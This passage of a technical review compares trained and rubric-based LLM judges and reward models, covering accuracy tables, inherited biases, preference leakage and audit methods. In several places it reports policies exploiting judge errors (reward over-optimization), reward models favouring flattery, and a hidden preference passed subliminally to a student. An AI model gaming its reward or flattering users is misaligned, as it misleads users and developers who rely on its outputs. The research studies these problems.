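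A comparison with RIFL, another trained rubric system, shows why shorter lists might help. Two responses explain the difference between birding and bird watching, and one wrongly claims that people do the first with their eyes and the second with their ears. RIFL generated eight criteria, including organization, brevity and neutral tone. The wrong response met four of the eight, while the right one met two. Rubric-ARROW generated three criteria, all about the distinction between the two activities, and the right response met one while the wrong one met none. The example is hand-picked, and the judge was too harsh on the right response.

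Rewarding a rubric writer for ordering pairs correctly doesn't guarantee that its criteria are right. If the preferred story has shorter paragraphs, a rubric that asks for short paragraphs earns full reward. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in emotional-support conversations by also requiring the rubric writer to give the highest weight to the kind of support most common in the preferred reply. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) found that, for general prompts, reinforcement learning improved a rubric writer's accuracy on preference pairs but made its rubrics less faithful to those of experts.

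Jiang and colleagues alternated the two phases for three rounds, each on a different part of the data. The rubric writer doesn't change during a judge phase, so they could generate all the rubrics for that phase in advance.

### How much of the gain came from GPT-5-mini

The table shows average accuracy on the same ten sets of test pairs that Xu and colleagues used.

| Evaluator | How it judges | Average |
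|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, prompted for rubrics and checks | Pointwise | 57.3% |
| Rubric-ARROW, warm-up only | Pointwise | 69.3% |
| Rubric-ARROW | Pointwise | 73.1% |
| Rubric-ARROW, five votes | Pointwise | 75.6% |
| Rubric-RM | Pairwise | 70.1% |
| Rubric-ARM | Pairwise | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini rubrics, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite verdicts | Pairwise | 71.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted | – | 78.5% |

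Rubric-ARROW gained 15.8 points over the prompted model it started from. Of these, 12.0 came from the warm-up, which trained the rubric writer on OpenRubrics rubrics and the judge on GPT-5-mini's labels. Reinforcement learning on the OpenRubrics preference pairs, many of which other models had labelled, added the remaining 3.8.

This doesn't prove that GPT-5-mini was necessary. The warm-up may have mainly taught the small models to write usable rubrics and apply them consistently, and an open model might have provided equally good examples. A developer who wants independence from commercial models could test this by repeating the warm-up with an open labeller, or with people checking a few thousand criteria. Until someone does, the results support only the narrower claim that preference pairs can further improve a rubric judge after one batch of outside labels.

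Rubric-ARROW with five votes beat the prompted pipelines that Jiang and colleagues tested, and they also conclude from this that learned rubric judging is more reliable than direct prompting. But those pipelines used inexpensive models. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a somewhat stronger model, scored 78.5%, about three points above the five-vote version. Its largest lead was on precise instructions, where it scored 57.5% against 42.9% for a single Rubric-ARROW run. On HelpSteer3, where people chose the winners, the two were almost level at 70.6% and 70.2%. HelpSteer3 is closer to the subjective tasks for which developers want rubrics, so the overall average may understate how well the small Rubric-ARROW judge does on those tasks.

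Among trained systems, Rubric-ARROW's main advantage is convenience. Rubric-ARM is slightly more accurate, but it needs two responses to compare.

### Using Rubric-ARROW to train a policy

Jiang and colleagues first tested whether Rubric-ARROW could pick the best of several responses to each of 100 prompts from WildBench, a collection of real user requests. A frontier model scored the picks against the benchmark's own criteria. Rubric-RM and a Skywork scalar model began to pick worse responses once there were more than eight candidates. This is an early sign of reward over-optimization, since a flawed judge is more likely to find a response it overrates when it has more to choose from. Rubric-ARROW's picks stayed close to the best available. Training is a harder test of a judge than picking among finished responses, because the policy can gradually learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

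They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards from different sources. IFEval checks explicit constraints with code, while a language model picks the winners on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

| Source of reward | DPO: IFEval | DPO: Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval | GRPO: IFEval and AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 41.0 | 56.1 |
| Skywork scalar model | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63.0 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 48.6 | – |
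| Rubric-ARROW, warm-up only | 78.0 | 47.4 | 63.6 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 | 50.7 | 65.4 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 51.7 | 65.7 |

The last figure for Rubric-ARM is an average of the scores that Xu and colleagues published, calculated with Jiang and colleagues' method. The two systems are close on every measure, so judging responses separately doesn't seem to have lowered the scores much.

The GRPO column also shows that little of the improvement depends on rubrics. The scalar model raised the policy's score by 6.9 points, the warm-up version by 7.5 and the full method by 9.3. Rubrics helped most on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, where the policy scored 49.3 with Rubric-ARROW and 45.6 with the scalar model. Without the correction, the two policies scored almost the same. Rubric-ARROW may therefore put less pressure on the policy to write longer responses.

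Repeating DPO with fresh responses from the improved policy raised the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval average from 50.7 to 53.0. It also raised the score on a creative writing benchmark from 39.8 to 40.5. The same procedure with Rubric-ARM scored 39.3 on that benchmark. The 1.2-point difference is too small to show that either method is better for training models in creative writing, especially when a language model assigns the scores.

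Rubric-ARROW is fairly fast for a judge that generates explanations. It took 28 seconds to process 100 test items, compared with 34 for Rubric-ARM, 105 for Rubric-RM and between 171 and 382 for judges that write long reasoning. The times for the other judges come from earlier work, so differences in hardware could account for some of the gap. The advantage over Rubric-ARM is larger in GRPO, where Rubric-ARROW's pointwise design needs one rubric and eight judgments to score eight responses, instead of one rubric and 16 judgments.

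### Distilling rubrics from a teacher

Another way to get a rubric writer is to train it to imitate a stronger one. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, as the teacher in *CDRRM*. They thought existing rubrics were too long, and found that randomly deleting one to three criteria from each training rubric changed a judge's accuracy by at most 0.42 points.

To get shorter rubrics, the teacher analyzes the responses before it writes any criteria. It first picks the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as logic or safety, and assesses each response on them, quoting the words that support each assessment. It then compares the two assessments and writes a few criteria that explain why one response won. The rubric stays in the data only if the teacher picks the preferred response when judging with it. A small model is then trained to write such rubrics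 with SFT and no reinforcement learning.

| Qwen3-8B as the judge | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 76.4% |
| Rubrics the teacher wrote in one step | 79.0% |
| Rubrics from the comparison method | 85.8% |
| Rubrics from the comparison method, judge also fine-tuned | 87.0% |

Training the writer took only 3,000 examples, and training it on 1,000 worked almost as well, with an average of 85.6%. Fine-tuning the judge took another 3,000 examples and added little. For a developer with few pairs and access to a large open model, this approach takes much less work than three rounds of GRPO.

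But CDRRM's rubric writer is given both responses, whereas the writers in Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW are given only the prompt. In one example, the user asks for an executive summary, and the losing response breaks off mid-sentence and is full of headings that the user didn't request. The rubric's two hard rules forbid these two flaws, so the writer has in effect picked the winner before the judge runs. The gain over judging without a rubric may therefore come partly from running a trained model on the pair first.

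A rubric tailored to one pair is also a poor standard for other responses. Liu and Wang warn that criteria drawn from comparing responses can miss requirements that both meet or both break. If both lighthouse stories exceed the word limit, a rubric writer looking for differences has no reason to mention it, and a third story within the limit would get no credit for that. A rubric writer that sees only the prompt is a better fit for GRPO, because all the responses to a prompt should be scored on the same criteria.

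### Refining rubrics for a prompted judge

Shen and colleagues, who found that naive rubrics made GPT-4o less accurate, improved the rubrics without training the writer or the judge. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), uses no preference labels, which is an advantage for new tasks. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) notes that rubric methods often rely on such labels or on reference answers, which can be unavailable or expensive. RRD relies on frontier models instead:

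1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four sample responses to the prompt, and a language model proposes criteria after reading them.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. "Vivid language" might become "describes the sea through sound as well as sight".
3. A filter removes criteria that favour responses from Llama 3 8B over those from GPT-4o, and another removes near-duplicates.
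4. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals.

On JudgeBench, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Long lists tend to count the same quality more than once, so RRD adjusts the weights for correlation. If Σ is the matrix of variances and correlations between the criteria's results, the weights are Σ^(−1/2) multiplied by a column of ones. Two criteria with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 each get a weight of 1/√1.9, or 0.73. Together they count for 1.45 instead of 2, while an unrelated third criterion still counts for 1. Calculating these weights requires scored responses but no labels. The adjusted weights raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

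| Judge and rubric | JudgeBench | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o, rubric from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o, rubric from the prompt and samples | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o, RRD | 73.3% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no rubric | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, RRD | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Much of the JudgeBench gain seems to depend on sample responses written by Gemini. When GPT-4o wrote all the samples, accuracy was 62.3%, 11 points lower. JudgeBench questions have correct answers, so Gemini's samples may have contained those answers and led to criteria that favoured the right response. The improvement on Arena votes is better evidence that RRD helps with preferences, because most of those prompts have no single correct answer.

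The filter in step 3 also assumes that GPT-4o's responses are better than a small model's, rather than using human preferences. The assumption is usually right, but readers might prefer the small model's plainer story, and RRD would then discard the criterion that explains their preference. A developer with even a few hundred preference pairs could filter the criteria with those instead.

Shen and colleagues also used RRD to train policies, with GPT-4o proposing the criteria and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B checking them. The reward for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model rose by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubric methods. These percentages aren't fairly comparable, because each method measures progress with its own rubrics and a low starting score makes any rise look larger. Better evidence is that the trained model's completeness score rose by 12.5 points on HealthBench-Hard,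 a medical test with physician-written rubrics.

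## What biases a trained judge takes from its data, base model and teacher

A trained judge can pick up biases from the people or models that labelled its training pairs, from the pretrained model it is built on, and from any teacher whose rationales it learned to copy.

Training without a frontier teacher removes the teacher's biases but can increase those from the base model and the data. Human labels cost more than machine labels, so a developer who switches to them will usually have fewer pairs, and a judge trained on fewer pairs stays closer to its base model. The judge can also pick up the human annotators' habits from their labels.

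### Length, lists, flattery and confidence

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such habits in 2,500 of the Skywork-Preference pairs. When only one response used list-style formatting, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The paper describes these labels as human, but most came from a reward model, so people may not be the only source of the skew.

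They then tested four reward models trained on this data. For each of five features, GPT-4o wrote pairs that differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged each of 100 pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness. They disagreed on only 12.6% of the pairs about lists, because people favored lists about as often as the models did. The prompts were one-sentence questions, where a list often helps, so this test can't detect a judge that wrongly favors lists in the lighthouse stories too.

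The trained reward models were less biased toward flattery than frontier judges. Prompted versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering response roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time and the reward models chose it at a similar rate. But the reward models often chose flattery on different pairs than people did, and they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of these pairs.

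Written instructions to a labelling model don't reliably stop a reward model trained on its labels from favouring sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma labelled pairs guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers to school mathematics problems. One answer was wrong and the other was correct, and the correct one was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model favoured the padded answers. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a bias towards length, were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

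All five models also penalized hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues didn't trace this to the labels, so it's unclear whether annotators also dislike hedging. Either way, the bias is harmful in a reward because it teaches a policy to sound certain when it isn't.

Datasets differ in whether the preferred response is usually longer or shorter. Cao and colleagues found that it tended to be longer in Nectar, a public preference dataset, and shorter in PPE Best-of-K. A judge trained on both may show no overall length bias but still be wrong about length on each dataset.

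### Values from the base model

A reward model's base model was pretrained on far more text than any preference dataset contains, and some of what it learned survives reward training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma model scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

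Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. This pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities the underlying language models assign to those words, before and after instruction tuning.

To see how much preference data it takes to remove the difference, they trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With roughly 100,000 preference pairs, more than twice as many as HelpSteer3 has, the Llama and Gemma models ended up close together, but both still differed from a model built on Qwen. Another team had trained two models on more than 630,000 pairs, using a method designed to preserve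 the base model's abilities, and those two still differed strikingly from each other.

The lean found in one-word answers may not carry over to stories. If it does, a Gemma-based judge might slightly overrate the version in which the keeper forgives his brother, but nobody has measured that. There is evidence that the base model matters for longer text in other ways. Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share a training pipeline but have different bases. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right, the version built on Qwen3 8B favored the user's answer 24% of the time, the Llama 3.1 8B version 31%, and the small Qwen3 0.6B version 43%.

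Reward models also tend to favour responses from related models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared how reward models ranked responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and each tended to rank its own base model's responses slightly higher than other reward models did. Fein and colleagues used a more fine-grained measure of a similar effect, correlating rewards with how typical each response was of a particular model's style. The correlations averaged about 0.1, though they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. This effect is small for ranking finished responses, but it may matter more when a developer builds the policy and the reward model from the same family, as many do.

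### Language

A pairwise judge may also favour one language over another. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages and asked which of two answers was right. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. For Prometheus 2, an open model trained as a judge, the gaps were smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business.

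When judges compared an English answer with one in another language, most favoured the English one if the question was in English. If the question was in the other language, their preferences differed. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, still almost always leaned towards English, while M-Prometheus, a judge trained on several languages, almost always leaned towards the language of the question. M-Prometheus was the most accurate open judge in English but less impressive on mixed-language pairs, perhaps because its training data only compared answers in the same language.

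One explanation for the preference for English is that judges favour text they can predict easily, and their training data contains more English than any other language. Zhou and colleagues tested this using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Perplexity correlated only weakly with M-Prometheus's choices, at about −0.3 to −0.4, and a preference for English remained among pairs of answers with the same difference in perplexity. The bias therefore has another source too, though the study's design can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of judge training. The study used factual questions, and a preference for English would be harder to notice in comparisons of stories, which have no answer key.

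### Do judges favour their own writing?

The third route matters only if teachers have biases to pass on, and the obvious candidate is a preference for their own responses. Evidence for this self-preference is mixed. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' verdicts with reference judgments and found that models, including two trained to reason at length, picked their own responses as winners too often. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own medical answers more favourably than a panel of outside judges did. Dropping the rubric didn't weaken the effect, and hiding which model wrote each answer would remove very little of it.

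*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), by contrast, tested ten recent judges and found that their apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for confounding differences. In the raw scores, GPT-5.5 had rated its own work 0.86 points above other models' work, and Grok 4.3 had rated its own 0.67 points below.

A judge that can't solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer only because it can't see the error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how often the judge picks its own wrong answers, then subtracting how often it picks wrong answers written by a similarly capable model. Figures without such a baseline probably overstate self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) raises the same difficulty for favouritism within a model family, where real differences in quality can be mistaken for bias.

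### Preference leakage

A judge might also favour models that learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each of which served as both a writer of training data and a judge:

1. Each of the three wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback.
2. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each set of responses, which made six students. They started from versions without instruction tuning, which might already have learned from other models' outputs.
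3. They paired students with the same base, such as GPT-4o's Mistral and Gemini's Mistral, and had the judges compare their answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

If WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, the preference leakage score for models i and j is:

score = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

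If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50%. Each term is then (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%, so the score is also 20%.

| Data writers and judges | Student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral 7B | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
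| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen 2.5 14B | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Mistral 7B | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

If the win rates were symmetric, as in the worked example, 27.9% would mean that a student won 64% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 36% when the rival judged, a difference large enough to reverse the result of a test.

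The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama show only that the two judges agree with each other. If both judges gave GPT-4o's student 70% of wins, the formula would return exactly zero, whether or not readers agreed with them.

Li and colleagues then varied the link between judge and student, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| How the judge is linked to the student | Score |
|---|---|
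| The judge wrote the student's training responses | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's responses wrote them | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts |
| A close relative wrote them (GPT-4o's student, judged by GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote them (GPT-4o's student, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled pairs, for DPO | 5.2% |
| The student saw four of the judge's responses in its prompt, without training | −2.7% |

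The second row shows that the preference passes through an intermediary almost intact, which is a concern for anyone using open datasets of uncertain origin. The DPO row is more encouraging for preference data, because the student picked up much less of the frontier model's preference when that model only chose between responses it had not written.

Mixing in other data reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Li and colleagues varied the share of the judge's responses in the training set from 10% to 70%. The leakage score rose with that share, and they found no safe level. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming. Judges are therefore least trustworthy when they assess their own students on subjective tasks, which is where developers need them most.

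When asked to recognize their own students' responses, the judges did about as well as guessing, but a small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. The responses evidently carry traces of the students' teachers, and style seems to be part of this. When another model rewrote the responses to neutralize their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

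Paraphrasing the responses didn't help in a test against human labels, though. Li and colleagues took pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, and counted GPT-4's errors in each direction. The errors favoured the students by 17.8 points. The gap was 18.7 points after paraphrasing and 15.6 when the judge reasoned first. Measuring the bias on extra, held-out data and adjusting the verdicts to correct for it worked best, reducing the gap to 7.3.

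Evidence from real leaderboards is limited. AlpacaEval 2, which uses a GPT-4 judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did, but the difference could easily have causes other than judge bias.

### What a distilled judge inherits

Preference leakage concerns judges that favour students trained on related data. A separate question is whether a small judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts also learns GPT-4's favouritism towards its own responses. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Mistral 7B on verdicts and rationales from different teachers, all judging the same pairs. Then they tested it on pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse response, under instructions designed to make it bad, and another model had written the better one.

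| Teacher of the Mistral 7B judge | Accuracy when GPT-4 wrote the worse response | Agreement with Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4, corrected by Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3% | 60.8% |

GPT-4 was the better teacher on ordinary pairs and the worst on pairs where its own response should have lost. This is direct evidence that judges inherit bias from their teacher, but the judge already chose GPT-4's bad response about two thirds of the time before training. Fluent, detailed mistakes fool small models regardless of their teacher, so the experiment can't distinguish a learned preference for fluency and detail from a learned preference for GPT-4's writing. It also tests only one teacher suspected of passing on its bias.

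To test whether the bias came through labels or rationales, Liu and colleagues repeated the training using only pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had picked the same winner, so that only the rationales differed. The judge trained on GPT-4's data still did worse, but the gap shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0, and they conclude that labels and rationales both contribute. On a second training set, however, the gap grew slightly, from 6.1 points to 7.3. Both training sets therefore provide evidence that rationales contribute, but only the first provides evidence that labels do.

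The correction uses a small assistant model to filter out doubtful labels and rewrite the rationales to focus on serious flaws. With Qwen2.5 7B as the assistant, accuracy on the difficult pairs doubled to 37.3%. Using Qwen2.5 7B as the only teacher worked nearly as well on those pairs but somewhat worse elsewhere. A developer who needs written rationales can therefore avoid much of GPT-4's influence by using a teacher that runs on a single graphics card.

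### Auditing a trained judge

The first test uses pairs that differ in one feature. To make them, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because GPT-4o wrote both. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues added 12 kinds of irrelevant cue to HelpSteer3 pairs, including invented citations, emotional language and claims about what most people prefer. They count only pairs that the judge got right before the cue was added, so that they don't mistake its existing errors for bias. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) applies the same approach to dialect, testing 17 reward models on African American Language.

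Pairs of responses that differ in only one feature can reveal only the biases that someone thought to test. The judge's choices also have to be compared with people's, because a judge that picks responses with lists as often as its readers do isn't biased. Testing the judge on existing votes is cheaper. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects Arena pairs in which one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted, but the voter preferred the shorter one. A judge that always picks the shorter response would get a perfect score on this set, so the test also needs a matching set in which the voter preferred the longer response.

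For the second test, the developer splits the results by the model that wrote each response. If people choose Qwen's responses in 50% of comparisons and a Qwen-based judge chooses them in 58%, the judge favors Qwen by eight points more than people do. With 50 pairs per source, a gap that size could easily be chance. The split also doesn't show whether the judge favors Qwen's responses in particular or long answers in general, which Qwen may tend to write. The test can't be run if the dataset doesn't record which model wrote each response, which is another reason to trace provenance before training.

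The third test adds a second judge from an unrelated family, ideally one that did not write any of the responses, labels or rationales. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) used this check when ranking 22 models as judges of customer-service tasks. It ranked them by agreement with GPT-6.1 Sol and then with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.99, so favouritism towards one family is unlikely to explain the ranking. Biases that both reference judges share would go unnoticed, as they would with GPT-4o and Llama in the leakage experiment, and only human labels can expose them.

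Some transfers might escape all three tests. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge that had been told to love elephants scored lists of invented words or numbers, and the student picked up the preference from those scores. A reviewer would be unlikely to look for a preference for elephants in such lists. The judge was the student's own base model, which is another reason not to build a judge and student from the same base model without checking.

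### Correcting what the audit finds

Rebalancing the data is the simplest correction. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one, and trained the reward models further on the result. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery, two features the models had not favoured more than people did. A developer should therefore rebalance only the features that the audit shows to be a problem. The method also uses a frontier model to rewrite the responses, though an open model could probably do this.

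Another option is to edit the reward model after training. Fein and colleagues compared reward models' internal states for long and short correct answers, found the direction that separated them, and removed it. When the models then chose among 64 responses to each prompt, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and RewardBench 2 scores dropped by less than a point. The same technique reduced the penalty for hedging. It didn't work for agreement with users, because making the models agree less with users who were wrong also made them agree less with users who were right.

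Developers can also subtract a length penalty from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did this while training a small Llama policy with GRPO and a Skywork reward model. The responses got shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. Once longer responses no longer raised the reward, training apparently favored confident-sounding ones instead.

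Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of pairs can show whether a correction removed a bias or only moved it elsewhere, even if the labels are perfect, because the policy learns to write responses unlike any in the set. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none included enough information to tell which had happened. They recommend optimizing at least two different policies against the corrected reward, or using it to pick the best of many responses from each, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the resulting responses.

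## Trained judges compared with frontier models on subjective tasks

A judge trained on people's choices between stories will pick up some of those people's habits, but it may still predict their next choice better than a frontier model does. Four research teams have each trained a judge on preferences from one task and compared it with prompted models on new examples of the same task. All four judges beat the best prompted model, by 1 to 14 percentage points. Trained judges built for general use have done much worse on subjective tasks, and prompted frontier models often beat them.

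### What a fair comparison needs

The reference labels should come from people, preferably the people whose taste the judge has to predict. If a language model supplied the labels, the test measures how closely the judge agrees with that model. Readers and experts can also value different things, so a published comparison should report who labeled the data and what instructions they received.

A pairwise judge should receive each pair in both orders, and the frontier model should get the prompt and format that work best for it. The format can matter more than the choice of model. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) found in *MENLO* that GPT-4.1 matched human preferences on 41.7% of pairs when it graded each response alone, and on 59.2% when it graded the two side by side. A trained judge that scored 50% would beat GPT-4.1 only if GPT-4.1 graded each response alone. When Mikhailov and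 colleagues gave 12 prompted judges three versions of the same instructions, the ranking of the judges also changed with the wording. A few hundred labelled pairs from outside the test set are enough to choose a prompt.

If ties count as an outcome, the comparison also needs a baseline that always predicts the most common label. In the seven-language data of Mikhailov and colleagues, where annotators often called ties, this baseline was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5 and 68.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge.

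The comparison should name the exact frontier model, its date and its reasoning setting, and give error bars. For a judge with agreement p on n pairs, the 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This margin is about ±2 points for 2,480 pairs and ±6 for 263, the sizes of two tests described below. When two judges see the same pairs, counting the pairs that only one of them gets right is more informative. Suppose one judge alone is right on 372 of 2,480 pairs and the other alone on 248. The first leads by 124 pairs, or 5 points, with a margin of 1.96 × √(372 + 248) / 2,480, or 2 points. With the same proportions on 263 pairs, the margin would be about 6 points, and the 5-point lead could easily be due to chance. Noisy labels also shrink the measured gap, as explained earlier.

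### Stories from Reddit

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, met most of these standards. Their stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Raw vote counts are a poor guide to preference, so the team filtered them in four steps:

1. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments).
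2. They paired stories written for the same prompt, and dropped pairs whose vote totals differed by less than 25%.
3. They kept a pair only if the story with more votes went up later, so that a head start couldn't explain the win.
4. They balanced the lengths. The preferred story was the longer one in 65.25% of the remaining pairs, so they sorted the pairs into 100 groups by length difference and removed some until long and short winners were equally common.

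Filtering left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. To see whether the filtering helped, Fein and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter scalar models on less filtered data. With 395,000 pairs that ignored posting time, agreement levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that took posting time into account but not length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly preferred longer stories. The filtered set did better with far fewer pairs. However, part of this advantage comes from training and testing on similar data, because the test pairs went through the same filters and a model that prefers longer stories can't do well on a test balanced for length.

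| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained scalar model | 78% |
| Qwen 7B, trained to answer "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Trained to reason before answering | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58.1% |

Training raised a small Llama model's accuracy from not far above chance to five points above that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best frontier model tested. That lead is well outside the margin of error. Fein and colleagues made a reasonable effort to prompt the frontier models well. They wrote six prompts, chose the best one for each model family on 500 pairs from the training set, and averaged the results over both orders of the stories. Three of the prompts specified whose taste counted by telling the judge to predict which story would get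 more Reddit votes. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer Anthropic's newest model when the results appeared.

The scalar judge is also unusually independent of frontier models. Both the stories and the choices between them came from people, so the only language model involved was the pretrained Llama model the judge was built on.

The trained judge learned one forum's preferences, though. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and noticed that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while losing ones felt dry or confusing. Grammatical mistakes didn't usually separate the two. A lighthouse story that ends with a surprise about the letter would probably score well, but one that never reveals what the letter contains might not, even if a literary magazine would prefer it.

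### Testing the Reddit judge on new stories

The test pairs contain only human stories, but developers mostly need to grade machine-written ones. So Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories each for 40 of the prompts, and used the scalar judge to select the best and worst story for each prompt. Forty-six crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared the two stories, with 10 to 13 workers per pair. The workers chose the higher-scored story 57% of the time and the lower-scored one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices matched the workers' no better than chance.

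The judge's ranking therefore carries over to new writing, but weakly. Readers preferred its top-ranked story to its bottom-ranked one only slightly more often than not, although these should be the easiest pairs to tell apart, since they are the extremes of dozens of stories. The crowd workers were a different group from the Reddit voters, and two models given the same prompt may write stories that are much more alike than those of different human authors. The result is also less precise than one would expect from the number of votes, because there were only 40 prompts.

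### Expert ratings of machine-written texts

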